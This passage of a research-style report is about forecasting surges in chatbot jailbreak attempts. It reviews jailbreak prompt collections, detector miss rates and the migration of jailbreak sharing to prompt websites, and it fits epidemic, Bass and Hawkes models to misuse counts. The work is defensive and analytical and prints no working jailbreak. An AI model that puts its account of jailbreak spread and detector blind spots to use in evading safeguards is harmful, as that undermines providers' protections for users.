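The evidence on AI systems consists mostly of collections of prompts. Shen and colleagues gathered their 1,405 jailbreak prompts from 14 sources, including Reddit forums, Discord chat groups and prompt-sharing websites. They found 131 clusters of similarly worded prompts, which they call "communities." Of the 803 accounts that posted a jailbreak, 632 did so only once, while 28 kept improving their prompts for more than 100 days and posted an average of nine prompts each.

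The places where people shared jailbreaks changed during the year. Until August 2023, between 62% and 100% of each month's prompts came from Reddit and Discord. From September, more than 75% came from websites that collect prompts, mainly FlowGPT. A forecaster who watched only Reddit would have seen jailbreak activity fade in the autumn, even though much of it had only moved to these websites. The website JailbreakChat also stopped adding prompts after May 2023, and some of the Discord groups went quiet in the spring or summer.

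Part of that movement may be a change in what people were posting. To build JAILBREAKSOVERTIME, a dataset for testing jailbreak detectors, Piet and colleagues reviewed a version of the same collection that had 2,674 prompts after duplicates were removed. They discarded 1,036 prompts from FlowGPT because these were long role-play stories for obtaining sexually explicit text and could not be used to request anything else. Only about 900 of the 2,674 were jailbreaks that worked with any forbidden request. So a jump in posts labelled "jailbreak" on a site like FlowGPT may mean little to a provider worried about crime.

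Even a clean count of posts would be hard to use as a warning. The 1,405 prompts appeared over about 56 weeks, an average of 25 new jailbreaks a week. Since hardly a week passed without one, knowing that someone has published a jailbreak can't raise a forecast above the base rate. The forecaster has to identify the few posts that many people will copy before the copying starts.

JAILBREAKSOVERTIME, the dataset on which a fixed detector's misses rose from 0.2% to 5.5%, covers ten months of 2023 and has a date for every prompt. About 3,000 of its 3,900 jailbreaks come from a simulation, so it does not supply the missing record of attempts. Piet and colleagues took old copies of JailbreakChat, where users voted for prompts that worked, and drew ten prompts for each day. Half the draws imitated novices, who pick prompts in proportion to their total votes. The other half imitated experienced users,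 who pick the prompts whose votes are rising fastest.

This is a reasonable way to test whether a detector can keep up as the popular prompts change, which was the purpose. It can't show a surge, though, because the number of simulated attempts is fixed at ten per day. The researchers also treated the day a prompt's votes peaked as its first appearance and discarded the earlier votes, which removed the rise in popularity that a forecaster most wants to see.

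Of the rest, about 900 are the prompts from the forum collection, which people had posted but not necessarily used. Only 54 came from WildChat, where someone had sent them to a chatbot. That is about one in 365 of the WildChat messages in the dataset, or roughly five a month, which is far too few to show whether attempts rose after a particular post.

The rise in misses to 5.5% therefore reflects how quickly the popular wordings on a website moved away from those of the first month. A fixed filter's misses would have grown more slowly if real users had kept using old wordings for longer than the voters did, and faster if they had switched immediately to new ones.

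### How to connect posts with attempts

A provider could use its own logs to test whether early attention to a published jailbreak predicts a surge in attempts. It would first list every new jailbreak posted on a fixed set of sites, including those nobody noticed. For each post, it would record the time and an early measure of attention, such as votes in the first six hours. The early cut-off matters because a surge can bring the post more votes, so a total taken a month later would reflect the surge it was meant to predict.

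Next, the provider would search its stored conversations for wording close to each published prompt and count the daily matches for four weeks before and after the post. Earlier matches would show that people had been sharing the prompt privately, like the attackers with their 18 secret flaws, and later ones would show how quickly strangers picked it up. The provider should use the same detector throughout and note the day it blocked the prompt.

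Matches to a new prompt can rise by more than total attempts do, because some people switch to it from older jailbreaks. If people use the prompt 6,000 times in its first week, but would otherwise have sent an older jailbreak in 5,000 of those cases, total attempts rise by only 1,000. The provider would need both numbers, since its engineers use the first to decide which prompt to block and its managers use the second to decide whether to bring in more reviewers.

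There is also the question of what people are reacting to. A popular post contains a usable prompt, but it also spreads the news that the model can be broken, and that news alone may send people to try their luck. Some researchers announce that they have broken a model and keep the method to themselves. These announcements bring publicity without giving anyone a prompt to copy, so the provider can compare them with ordinary publications. With invented figures:

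| Week | Average flagged attempts |
|---|---|
| Ordinary week | 14,000 |
| After an announcement without the method | 16,000 |
| After an announcement with the method | 21,000 |

In this example, publicity would account for 2,000 extra attempts and publishing the method for another 5,000. If the last two rows were equal, publishing the method would add no attempts, and a forecaster could use news coverage and ignore the forums.

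The comparison is only fair if the two kinds of announcement are otherwise alike, and they may not be. Researchers are more likely to withhold a method that is dangerous or still works, and a professional's blog reaches a different audience from an anonymous post. A provider could avoid this problem by working with researchers who report jailbreaks to it privately and plan to publish anyway. They would announce the jailbreak first and release the method after a random delay of one to six weeks. If attempts rose when the method was released, regardless of the delay, the method would be the likely cause. Because the experiment involves publishing jailbreaks, the provider should restrict it to prompts that it has already blocked and that produce nothing worse than rude jokes, although the results would then apply mainly to harmless jailbreaks.

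### Where the comparison with software fails

Software users have to install a patch themselves, and many never do. Two years after the Log4Shell disclosure, roughly 125,000 servers were still potentially vulnerable, according to a press report that Singh and colleagues cite. That gave attackers a reason to keep trying. The company behind a chatbot can block a jailbreak prompt for all its users in an afternoon, so attempts with that prompt should die out faster. But they may not, since the oldest of the five most effective prompts that Shen and colleagues tested had been online for more than 240 days.

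A provider's fix also reveals less to attackers than a software patch does. Anyone can download a patch and compare it with the old version, which may be why attacks came sooner when a patch accompanied the announcement. When a provider changes its filter, outsiders see only that a prompt has stopped working. They have to experiment to find out what changed, and each experiment is another misuse attempt. So a fix might increase attempts on a chatbot by frustrating attackers, rather than by giving them information as a software patch does.

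A software flaw and a way to exploit it are usually published separately. Of the flaws in Mosk's data from before Glasswing, fewer than 5% in any group of firms had public exploit code by October 2026. A jailbreak post normally contains the working prompt, so it should be compared to the release of exploit code. The 16 and 40 days in the study by Arora and colleagues are therefore a bad guide to lead time for jailbreaks, because attackers presumably spent much of that time writing tools. Someone who reads a jailbreak post can paste the prompt into a chatbot within a minute. The first attempts may come on the same day, so a weekly forecast would often be too late to help.

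When an attack takes little skill, more people can join in, but they probably also stop sooner. Volunteer hackers with ready-made tools lost interest in the war in Ukraine within weeks, and a teenager with a borrowed prompt has even less reason to continue. The users behind the 28 accounts, who worked on their prompts for months, are more like professional attackers, but nobody knows what share of attempts comes from such users.

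A software exploit normally works on one product. Log4Shell was so serious because thousands of products contained the same component. Jailbreaks may often work across products, since a wording that gets around one model's training can work on another's. In Shen and colleagues' tests, the five most effective prompts succeeded about 95% of the time on both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, though both models came from the same company. A provider therefore has to watch for jailbreaks of its competitors' models too. Mosk used the Chinese firms as an unaffected comparison group, but a provider can't use a competitor that way if the same post leads people to try jailbreaks on both.

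Finally, attacks on software are easier to count than jailbreaks. Every connection to an unused address is suspicious, and a known exploit has a recognisable form even when disguised, whereas a jailbreak has to be found among millions of ordinary conversations. Piet and colleagues found that a detector retrained every week on its own labels caught 99.7% of jailbreaks while wrongly flagging 0.1% of harmless prompts. On the invented provider's 20 million daily conversations, 0.1% would be 20,000 false alarms a day, ten times the 2,000 flags it gets now. If attempts doubled from 2,000 to 4,000 a day, that detector's daily total would rise by only about 9%.

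Weekly retraining also makes forecasting harder because it changes the tool used to count attempts every week. It works only while jailbreaks change slowly, and Piet and colleagues expect it to fail when a completely new technique appears, which is when a provider most needs an accurate count. Their second method can recognise new techniques by testing whether a suspicious prompt makes a model answer other harmful questions. But it examines only conversations in which the model gave a harmful answer, so it misses every failed attempt. A provider that relied on it would see a surge in attempts using a new jailbreak only if the model complied.

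## Modelling how an attack method spreads

Some people try a jailbreak because a launch or a news story gave them the idea, and others because they saw someone else use it. Forecasters need to tell these apart because attempts prompted by a story end when the story is old, while copied attempts can lead to more copying. Epidemiologists, marketing researchers and statisticians have developed models that could describe both kinds of attempt, and researchers have fitted some of them to attacks on software. Providers don't publish the daily counts needed to fit them to jailbreaks, so any jailbreak figures have to be invented.

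### The epidemic model

The susceptible-infected-removed (SIR) model divides a population of N people into three groups. For a jailbreak, the susceptible (S) are people who might use the prompt but haven't yet, the infected (I) are using it and passing it on, and the removed (R) have stopped. Two rates move people from group to group:

new users per day = β × I × S / N

users who stop per day = γ × I

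Here β is the number of people one active user would lead to adopt the method each day if everyone else were still susceptible, and γ is the share of active users who stop each day. The factor S / N slows the spread as fewer susceptible people remain. Multiplying I by the number of attempts each active user makes each day gives the total daily attempts.

Suppose β is 0.6 and γ is 0.2. An active user then continues for five days on average (1 / 0.2) and recruits three others (0.6 × 5). At first, the number of active users grows at a rate of 0.4 a day, doubling every 1.7 days. The number peaks when a third of the population is still susceptible, because each user then recruits only one replacement. About 94% of the population eventually tries the prompt.

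A provider's fix mainly raises γ, because people give up once the prompt fails. If the average user now stops after one day instead of five, γ is 1 and each user recruits 0.6 others, so the number of active users halves every 1.7 days. Attempts don't stop at once, since people have to send the blocked prompt to find out it no longer works.

Real rates also vary from day to day. *A stochastic SIR model for cyber contagion* (Hillairet, Lopez and Sopgoui, 2026) lets the rates vary randomly and treats infections from outside a firm separately from those that spread between its subsidiaries. The paper applies the model to the LockBit ransomware attacks of May to July 2024 and to 2,929 firms in the Paris region. The model produces a range of losses with probabilities, such as a 50% chance that an insurer would have to cover losses of up to two days' revenue over a 100-day incident. A jailbreak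 forecast also needs probabilities, because a single curve doesn't give the chance of passing 28,000 flags in a week. Forums could take the place of firms, with a prompt spreading quickly within one forum and occasionally reaching another. But one ransomware episode provides little evidence of how widely the rates should vary.

### The Bass model

In the SIR model, people can only pick up a jailbreak from another user. The Bass model, which marketing researchers use to forecast sales of new products, adds outside influence:

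new users per day = (p + q × A / N) × (N − A)

N is now the number of people who will ever try the jailbreak, and A is the number who have tried it so far. Outside influence, such as a news story, leads a share p of the remaining people to try it each day. The imitation rate q works like β, so the influence of other users grows with the share who have already tried it. According to *The dynamics of innovation diffusion* (Langrené, Liu and colleagues, 2026), the number of new users per day peaks after (ln q − ln p) / (p + q) days, where ln is the natural logarithm.

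Suppose 20,000 people will eventually try a jailbreak once each, and q is 0.4 a day. If p is 0.01, the peak comes on day 9, and about 5,800 people try the jailbreak in the first week. If heavy news coverage raises p to 0.05, the peak comes between days 4 and 5, and about 14,300 people try it in the first week. The invented provider usually has 14,000 flags a week, so the slower spread brings the total to 19,800, which is below the surge threshold, and the faster one brings it to 28,300, just above it. The eventual total is the same in both cases, as it was for full and limited disclosure of software flaws.

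In the Bass model, users never stop using the method, so there is no natural place for a fix. Langrené and colleagues describe an extension from 1994 that multiplies the number of new users by a factor for changes in price and similar conditions. A provider could set that factor to 1 before a fix and to 0.1 afterwards. It could also use a model that combines Bass and SIR. *The Limits to Learning a Diffusion Model* (Baek, Farias and colleagues, 2020) presents one in which people can start through outside influence (p) or imitation and can also stop (γ). Setting p to zero gives the SIR model, and setting γ to zero gives the Bass model.

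### The Hawkes process

The Hawkes process follows individual attempts instead of people. Each attempt briefly raises the rate at which further attempts arrive:

λ(t) = λ₀ + sum over earlier attempts of a × exp(−δ × (t − tᵢ))

λ(t) is the expected number of attempts per day at time t, and λ₀ is the rate of attempts that no earlier attempt set off. An attempt at time tᵢ raises the rate by a, and this boost fades at the decay rate δ. When δ is 0.5 a day, half of the boost is gone after 1.4 days. Over its whole life, the boost produces a / δ further attempts on average. This is the branching ratio, n.

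If n is below 1, an attempt that starts a chain leads to a total of 1 + n + n² + … = 1 / (1 − n) attempts, including itself. The total is two when n is 0.5 and five when n is 0.8. The ordinary level of misuse also includes such chains. If the invented provider's 2,000 flags a day came from a process with n = 0.5, only 1,000 would be spontaneous.

Langrené and colleagues also describe how to rewrite the Bass model as a Hawkes process in which each person acts only once and the influence of earlier users never fades. The ordinary Hawkes process assumes that influence fades and that the supply of people never runs out. The second assumption is reasonable for a short rise involving a small share of a chatbot's users, but less so for a small forum where everyone interested soon tries the prompt.

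Researchers can measure the branching ratio directly on Reddit because each comment is linked to the item it replies to. Meagher and Friel (2025), in *Modelling superspreading dynamics and circadian rhythms in online discussion boards*, studied 117,787 posts and comments from the Irish forum r/ireland. Each drew 0.67 replies on average, so the average discussion had about three items. But they estimate that 58 to 62% of posts started no discussion, while a few started very long ones. Posts made between 4 a.m. and noon led to discussions of about four items on average, compared with 2.5 for those made between mid-afternoon and 2 a.m. Replies are not misuse attempts, but if jailbreak posts behave similarly, most will lead to no further attempts and few will be close to the average.

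Researchers can estimate the ratio by experiment when an attack passes between AI agents. In *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026), agents infected early on passed the attack to an average of 1.3 to 2.1 others each, though a single agent that infected 19 raised one of the estimates.

### Outside events that look like imitation

A basic Hawkes process has only one explanation for a burst of attacks, which is that they triggered one another. If a newly published flaw prompts ten attackers to act separately on the same day, the fitted branching ratio rises although none of them copied anyone. Boumezoued, Cherkaoui and Hillairet (2023), in *Cyber risk modeling using a two-phase Hawkes process with external excitation*, therefore added a term for outside events:

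λ(t) = λ₀ + sum over outside events of b × exp(−δ × (t − sₖ)) + sum over earlier attacks of a × exp(−δ × (t − tᵢ))

An outside event at time sₖ raises the attack rate by b, which directly causes b / δ attacks on average. In that work, the outside events are published software flaws. For a chatbot, they could be launches, news stories and jailbreak posts.

The model was tested on three days of simulated attacks with known parameters. About 40 outside events arrived per day, each directly causing about 14 attacks, and the true branching ratio was 0.71. The full model estimated it at 0.69. Leaving the outside events out of the model raised that estimate to 1.04 and the estimated background rate from 3 attacks a day to 49, compared with a true rate of 5. The outside events were deliberately made strong and the test used a single simulated history, so the size of the error is not typical, but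 its direction is what one would expect.

The error matters because the true ratio, 0.71, is below 1 and the estimate, 1.04, is above it. At 0.71, each attack leads to 0.71 others on average, those lead to 0.50, and the whole chain comes to about 3.4 attacks. At 1.04, each generation is 4% larger than the one before, so the total grows without limit. With a decay rate of 0.5 a day, a forecaster using the estimate would expect attacks to double about every five weeks for as long as the ratio stayed at 1.04. At the true ratio, the effect of any outside event would halve about every five days.

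A ratio above 1 means exponential growth. Sornette (2026) points out in *Transient Supercriticality in Hawkes Processes* that this produces a finite number of events in any finite period, so the model doesn't break down, although some texts treat such a ratio as a sign that it does. Every epidemic wave starts with exponential growth and ends when conditions change. So a forecaster shouldn't rule out a ratio above 1 for a few days after a jailbreak appears, but it would be a mistake to infer one from a burst that outside events caused, or to assume that it will last.

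Boumezoued and colleagues then fitted the model to the 2,528 cyberattacks recorded for 2021 in Hackmageddon, a public list of significant incidents. They repeated the fit with longer and longer lists of published flaws:

| Outside events in the model | Flaws in 2021 | Branching ratio |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.61 |
| Flaws named in Hackmageddon's attack records | 128 | 0.58 |
| CISA's catalogue of exploited flaws | 175 | 0.56 |
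| US national database, severity score above 5 | 17,829 | 0.36 |

The paper concludes that much of what had looked like contagion was a response to newly published flaws. The first three estimates are too close together to support this, so the conclusion depends on the fourth, which comes from the version of the model that best matched the timing of the attacks. That version implies that newly published flaws directly caused about two of the seven attacks a day, even though attackers never use most of the roughly 49 flaws added to the national database daily. If flaws and attack reports both appear mostly on working days, that shared pattern could look like cause and effect in the model. All four versions also give an average of about seven attacks a day, so a forecaster can't use the total to choose between them.

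### The first week after a launch

The invented provider can use the Hawkes process for its launch on 9 March. Suppose the launch directly causes D = 10,000 extra attempts, by people reacting to the launch itself and not to other users, and that the decay rate δ is 0.5 a day. The launch then raises the rate by δ × D, or 5,000 attempts a day, at first. Without imitation, this extra rate would fade at δ. With imitation, new attempts partly replace the lost ones, so it fades at only δ × (1 − n). Adding up the days gives:

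extra attempts by day t = D / (1 − n) × (1 − exp(−δ × (1 − n) × t))

The same result follows from the expected count that Callegaro, Fontana and colleagues (2025), in *A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks*, give for a Hawkes process. When n is 0.5, for example, D / (1 − n) is 20,000. After seven days the exponential term is exp(−1.75), or 0.174, so 82.6% of the 20,000 attempts have arrived, which is about 16,500. Effects simply add up in this model, so the provider can add the extra attempts to its usual 14,000:

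| Branching ratio n | Extra attempts in week one | Total in week one | Surge (over 28,000)? | Extra attempts still to come |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9,700 | 23,700 | no | 300 |
| 0.3 | 13,100 | 27,100 | no | 1,200 |
| 0.5 | 16,500 | 30,500 | yes | 3,500 |
| 0.8 | 25,200 | 39,200 | yes | 24,800 |

The launch is on a Tuesday, so the forecast week of 8 to 14 March includes only six days of this effect. That lowers the extra attempts to 12,500, 15,500 and 22,600 for the three positive ratios, but it doesn't change which ratios produce a surge.

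At n = 0.8, as many extra attempts arrive after the first week as during it. About 12,500 of them come in the second week, bringing that week's total to 26,500. This is not a surge under the provider's rule, but the reviewers would have almost twice their usual work for a second week.

Over a full seven days, the total reaches the threshold at a ratio of about 0.36. If the provider borrowed its ratio from the Hackmageddon results, the estimate of 0.36 from the version with outside events would put the total about 40 flags below the threshold, while the 0.61 from the version without them would put it about 5,000 above. Those ratios describe attacks on software and may be quite wrong for a chatbot, but the gap shows that the choice of outside events can change whether the forecast exceeds the threshold.

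### What a fix does, and when

In the Hawkes process, a successful fix lowers n because people have no reason to copy an attempt that fails. Suppose n is 0.8 and the provider blocks the most popular jailbreak on day three, which cuts n to 0.2 for later attempts. About 13,000 extra attempts have already happened, and the people they inspired are still active. Another 7,400 arrive by the end of the week. The fix lowers the first week's extra attempts from 25,200 to 20,300, which is still a surge, but it lowers the eventual total from 50,000 to 22,200.

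Boumezoued and colleagues model the response to an attack as a second phase in which outside events stop having any effect, the background rate falls, earlier attacks lose some of their influence, and new attacks become less contagious. In one simulated ten-day history, the response began on day three and three more attacks followed, compared with 14 without a response. The researchers chose the size of these changes because the public data don't record when victims repaired their systems. The simulation therefore shows how to model a fix, but it isn't evidence that fixes work this well.

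A provider may also find it hard to tell that a fix has worked. Sornette applied his method to the 2015 outbreak of MERS, a respiratory disease, in South Korea. People who fell ill from 28 May onwards infected fewer than one other person each on average, but the number of new cases peaked after that date because people infected earlier were still falling ill. Similarly, jailbreak attempts could keep rising for a day or two after copying had begun to die out.

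The time until the fix is uncertain. *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (Cosandal, Etcibasi and colleagues, 2026) models a software flaw that attracts attackers, who attract others until the defender finds and patches it. In one version, the expected number of exploits before the patch is finite only if the attackers' growth rate is below both the rate at which the defender finds flaws and the effective rate at which it patches them. In the baseline example, these three rates are 0.15, 0.25 and 0.20, and a flaw is exploited 34 times on average. If AI doubles the capabilities of both sides, the attackers' growth rate rises to 0.55, above the defender's discovery rate of 0.50, and the expected number of exploits becomes infinite.

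The average number of exploits per flaw is infinite, even though each flaw suffers only finitely many, because a few flaws stay open for a very long time while the number of attackers keeps growing exponentially. The same could happen with a jailbreak whose use grows exponentially at a rate of 0.4 a day if the provider takes five days on average to block it, with the same chance of success every day. The chance that the jailbreak still works then shrinks at a rate of only 0.2 a day, more slowly than its use grows, so the rare long delays make the average infinite.

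In practice the supply of interested people would run out, as in the SIR model. Cosandal and colleagues also model attackers whose interest fades, and in that version the expected number stays finite. Their figures illustrate the mathematics and don't come from observed attacks, but they give a provider good reason to look at how long its slowest fixes take as well as the average.

### Early data fit several curves

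In the SIR example, suppose ten people start using the prompt. After a week, about 160 people are using it, whether the population is 10,000 or 100,000, because hardly anyone in either has tried it yet. Eventually, about 9,400 people try it in the smaller population and 94,000 in the larger one. A forecaster with only the first week's data couldn't tell which total to expect.

Baek and colleagues proved that when a product spreads mostly by imitation, no method can reliably estimate from adoption data alone how many people will eventually adopt it until at least two-thirds of the way to the peak in new adoptions. If new users of a jailbreak were going to peak on day nine, the forecaster would have to wait until at least day six. The rates of spread are much easier to estimate. If a filter detects a constant 80% of users, the estimated rates stay the same and the population looks 20% smaller.

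Forecasts for real products show the same weakness. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Residential Solar Power Systems* (2026), a Bass model fitted to early sales of solar panels had an average error of 47% on later quarters, compared with 16% for the best model. *Predicting future insurance markets* (2026) describes one remedy, borrowing the parameters from similar products. A provider could estimate them from the number of people who tried each earlier jailbreak of its models, including the jailbreaks that never caught on.

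Even a complete curve may not be enough to identify its cause. In the launch example with n = 0.5, the extra attempts eventually total 20,000 and fade at 0.25 a day. A launch that directly caused 20,000 attempts, with no imitation and the same decay rate, would produce exactly the same expected number on every day. The right response would differ, because blocking the most-copied prompt might prevent many attempts if imitation were spreading them, but there would be no copying to interrupt if the launch had caused them all directly.

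Sornette found this ambiguity in simulated data from a temporary outbreak in which each event triggered about 1.28 others. When he also had to estimate how quickly an event's influence faded, he overestimated how long it lasted by a factor of 2.5 and put the ratio at 1.71 instead of 1.28. His estimate of the growth rate was still almost right, at 0.280 instead of 0.279. A provider in this position could trust its estimate of how fast attempts were growing and could tell that the ratio was above 1, but it couldn't trust the ratio's estimated value.

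### Weekly counts hide the decay

With a decay rate of 0.5 a day, 97% of a launch's direct effect arrives within a week. A weekly total therefore contains almost the entire rise and fall, so we can't tell from it how quickly one attempt led to another. Boumezoued and colleagues found the same problem when they fitted their model to simulated counts of attacks in two-day intervals. Several sets of parameters matched equally well, and the estimated branching ratio was wrong. They recovered the correct ratio when they used the exact date of every attack and flaw. Two-day intervals were too coarse because the influence of a simulated attack faded by two-thirds in 16 hours.

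There is a shortcut for estimating n from counts in longer periods. *Intermittency in firm bankruptcies from register data* (2026) applies it to companies, using a method that Hardiman and Bouchaud published in 2014. Copying makes counts fluctuate more than they would if events were independent, and the method turns the excess into a ratio:

n = 1 − √(mean / variance)

The bankruptcy study first removed slow changes such as the economic cycle, which would otherwise have inflated the result. The invented provider's figures show how large this error can be. Seven of the eight weeks used earlier to define a surge had between 13,100 and 14,800 flags, with a mean of 13,900 and a variance of about 323,000. The formula gives n = 0.79, but ordinary weekly traffic changes of about 4% would produce the same variance even if no user copied another. Including the eighth week, which had 31,000 flags,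 raises the estimate to 0.98.

### One operator can look like a crowd

One person with a script could have produced that week's 31,000 flags, just as two addresses produced most of GreyNoise's honeypot sessions. Automation makes this more likely. Cosandal and colleagues cite a 2026 campaign in which one attacker used hundreds of AI agents to exploit flaws in PaperCut software and broke into at least 440 installations in 48 countries. A researcher who saw only the times and places of the break-ins might well have concluded that a technique was spreading between groups of attackers.

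Sornette uses the timing of events to separate imitation from an outside surge. Copied events follow earlier ones after a typical delay, whereas outside events arrive regardless of what came before. He fits one model in which the branching ratio rises temporarily and another in which the rate of outside events does, then selects the one that fits the data better. In his simulations of purely external surges, this method wrongly estimated a branching ratio above 1 less than 1% of the time. He warns that a wrong assumption about how quickly influence fades can make an external surge look like imitation.

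Scripted requests could invalidate this test, because they follow one another at short, regular intervals, much as copied attacks would. The provider should first group attempts by account, payment method and wording, and count each group once, at its first attempt. If grouping lowers the estimated ratio from 0.8 to 0.2, most of the apparent contagion was repetition by the same operators. Grouping by wording can also hide spread, because it merges people who independently paste the same jailbreak. The provider could calculate the ratio with and without grouping by wording and compare the results.

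### Attackers change methods after a fix

All these models are simplest when they follow a single jailbreak, but users often switch to another once the first is blocked. Chung, Chaddha and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI and Digital Ecosystem Resilience*, a survey of research on false narratives online, note that such narratives adapt to countermeasures, and warn that SIR models describe how something spreads but often leave out why. In an SIR model, a user who gives up a blocked prompt counts as removed, like a patient who has recovered and is immune. But a user who still wants the forbidden answer is immediately susceptible to the next jailbreak.

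The second phase of the model by Boumezoued and colleagues has the same gap, since it assumes that no new flaw triggers an attack once the response begins. For a chatbot, this would mean that nobody posts a new jailbreak after the provider blocks the old one.

Langrené and colleagues describe a Bass model from marketing for successive versions of a product, in which sales of a new version come partly from new customers and partly from buyers of the old one. A provider could model jailbreaks the same way, since users who switch from an old prompt to a new one don't add to the total number of attempts. If it modelled the two prompts separately, it might mistake the switch for a successful fix of the old prompt and an outbreak of the new one, when total attempts had barely changed.

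To forecast the total, the provider could fit one Hawkes process to all misuse attempts and include its own fixes among the outside events. The provider would have to let b be negative for a fix and keep the overall rate from falling below zero. The sign of b would then show whether fixes usually reduce attempts or set off more retries and new methods than they prevent.

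## Turning event data into a probability

A Hawkes process gives an expected number of attempts, but the forecast for 8 to 14 March must give the probability that attempts exceed a threshold. The provider can calculate this in six steps: fix the target, build a baseline, list the events, estimate the effect of each type of event, combine the estimates and state how uncertain the result is. The arithmetic is simple, but the estimation is difficult because surges are rare and every estimate depends on a few weeks of data.

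### Fixing the target

The target is still a surge in weekly flags. To find past surges, the provider should run one version of its filter over all stored conversations. Checking 104 weeks takes 112 weeks of counts, because the first week needs eight earlier ones for comparison.

The model should predict something the provider counts itself, since public lists of incidents can show different trends. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared self-driving car incidents in the AI Incident Database, which relies on media reports, with the collisions that companies must report to California. The two monthly series had a correlation of only 0.12, so a model that predicted the database well would mostly be predicting news coverage.

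### The baseline

The baseline is the number of flags the provider would expect on a day when nothing special happens. A count regression estimates it as a product, choosing the values that best match past counts:

expected flags = conversations × flag rate × trend × weekday factor

For example, a provider might have 16 million conversations on a Saturday. If the flag rate started at one in 10,000 and has since risen by 2%, and the Saturday rate is 15% above average, the baseline is 16,000,000 × 0.0001 × 1.02 × 1.15, or about 1,877 flags. For a future Saturday, the provider also has to forecast the number of conversations.

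The UK Health Security Agency used a baseline like this for COVID-19, as Simms, Charlett and colleagues (2025) describe in *Adapting the Flexible Farrington Algorithm for daily situational awareness and alert system*. The agency fitted it to 42 days of positive tests in each of 316 English local authorities. It left out the latest two weeks so that a new outbreak couldn't raise the baseline, and it gave less weight to earlier days with unusually high counts.

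The agency initially used the number of tests as the exposure. When schools began mass testing in March 2021, the number of tests jumped and soon fell again, so the share of positive tests dropped and then rose, and more areas received a red warning. The agency concluded that the warnings were spurious and removed exposure from the model. A chatbot provider could have the same problem if a bank began using its model for customer service, which would add millions of conversations and hardly any misuse attempts. The provider could measure exposure separately for each type of customer instead of dropping it.

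The agency's forecasts were also less accurate for dates further ahead. Their typical error was about 40 cases a day for next-day forecasts and 103 for forecasts two weeks ahead, when the average was 216 cases a day.

The simplest count regression assumes a Poisson distribution, in which attempts arrive independently and the variance equals the mean. *Count data modeling and forecasting of malaria incidence* (2026) notes that this model often describes the mean well but underestimates the variance. The invented provider's seven ordinary weeks averaged 13,900 flags each, so the Poisson standard deviation would be √13,900, or 118. The actual standard deviation was 568. Misuse attempts vary more than the Poisson model predicts because copying, scripts and news stories make them arrive in bunches.

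Negative binomial regression allows for this with an extra parameter, k:

variance = mean + mean² / k

A k of 625 reproduces the standard deviation of 568. But a week of 28,000 flags would be 25 standard deviations above the mean, so a surge is practically impossible under this model. If the provider includes the eighth week, with its 31,000 flags, k drops to about 7 and the chance of exceeding 28,000 rises to about 4%. That is a believable base rate, but it is the same every week, whether or not a launch is due. The provider should therefore fit the baseline mainly to ordinary weeks and estimate the chance of a surge from events such as launches.

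More elaborate models may do worse. *Modeling Sparse and Bursty Vulnerability Sightings* (Bonhomme and Dulaunoy, 2025) forecasts how often particular software flaws will appear in exploit code, scanner detections and online posts. SARIMAX, a standard method that extrapolates from a series' own past, sometimes predicted negative numbers. Poisson regression gave steadier results, especially with weekly counts, though its forecasts were slow to fall after interest in a flaw collapsed. The study often had only 10 to 30 days of data per flaw, so a provider with two years of counts can experiment more.

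### Keeping an event log

For each event, someone at the provider writes down the date, the type and how much attention they expect it to get, before anyone looks at the counts for that week. If they waited, they would search harder for a cause in the weeks with surges, and would remember a minor forum post as important because a surge followed it. The log might look like this, with the last column filled in afterwards:

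| Entered | Event | Type | Expected attention | Surge that week? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 January 2027 | Faster model due on 12 January | Launch | Medium | No |
| 20 January 2027 | Jailbreak posted on a large forum that day | Jailbreak post | High | No |
| 8 February 2027 | Court verdict on a chatbot crime due on 11 February | News | High | No |

All three rows belong in the log even though no surge followed, for the same reason that launches that made no news belong there. The list of event types should be short and fixed in advance. With only ten launches on record, dividing them into image, voice and coding models would leave about three of each.

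The provider will probably have to reconstruct the log for earlier years, which reintroduces hindsight bias. News articles are a poor source for this, as they were for launches, and restricting a web search to old pages doesn't help. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) reports that a search for "wuhan" among pages from before December 2018 prominently featured the city's virology institute, which became world-famous only during the pandemic.

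Asking a language model to rate how important a past event looked at the time is even riskier. In *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025), a model given only Kodak's name, its stock symbol and the date 29 July 2020 put the probability that the share price rose at about 99.99%, evidently because it had learned the outcome in training. A provider could use a model released before the event rather than rely on companies' stated training cutoffs, which aren't reliable. The provider doesn't need ratings for its own launches, because its release calendar lists them all and wasn't compiled with surges in mind.

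The log should also give the hour of each event and the hour when the provider learned of it. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy compared the dates of the first recorded attack and the first recorded fix for 455 software flaws. For 89 of them, they couldn't tell which came first because both fell on the same day. The provider would have the same problem if it logged only the dates of a forum post and a rise in attempts that happened on the same day.

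### A forecast of 32% or 19%

The 25% forecast given earlier assumed two surges in eight launches and a launch date that was certain. Suppose that the provider has now completed its log and found the following:

| | Weeks | Weeks with a surge | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch | 10 | 4 | 40% |
| No launch | 94 | 2 | 2.1% |
| All | 104 | 6 | 5.8% |

The engineers also admit that the launch on 9 March could slip, and put the chance that it goes ahead that week at 80%. The raw frequencies then give:

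P(surge) = 0.8 × 0.40 + 0.2 × 0.021 = 32%

The 40% comes from only ten weeks. By the usual 95% standard, four surges in ten launches are compatible with any true rate from 12% to 74%. One common remedy is to pull the estimate towards the overall rate. The provider adds ten imaginary weeks in which surges happen at the overall rate of 5.8%, which adds 0.58 of a surge:

launch rate = (4 + 0.58) / (10 + 10) = 23%

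P(surge) = 0.8 × 0.23 + 0.2 × 0.021 = 19%

*Hierarchical Empirical-Bayes Forecasting of Sparse Counts with Exposure* (Gudavadze, 2026) uses the same formula to forecast bookings in small airline markets. The formula gives a market's own record a weight of S / (S + b), where S is the amount of data and b is the strength of the prior. Here both are ten weeks, so the 40% and the 5.8% count equally. In a simulation of 400 markets with two weeks of data each, the method had an error score of 0.525, compared with 0.731 for estimating each market separately and 0.585 for using one rate for all of them. But the simulation favours the method because it drew the markets' true rates from the type of distribution the method assumes.

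Gudavadze also estimates b from the data. If the 400 markets differ greatly, b is small and the estimate for each market stays close to that market's own rate. A provider with four or five types of event can't measure such differences well, so the figure of ten weeks is a judgement.

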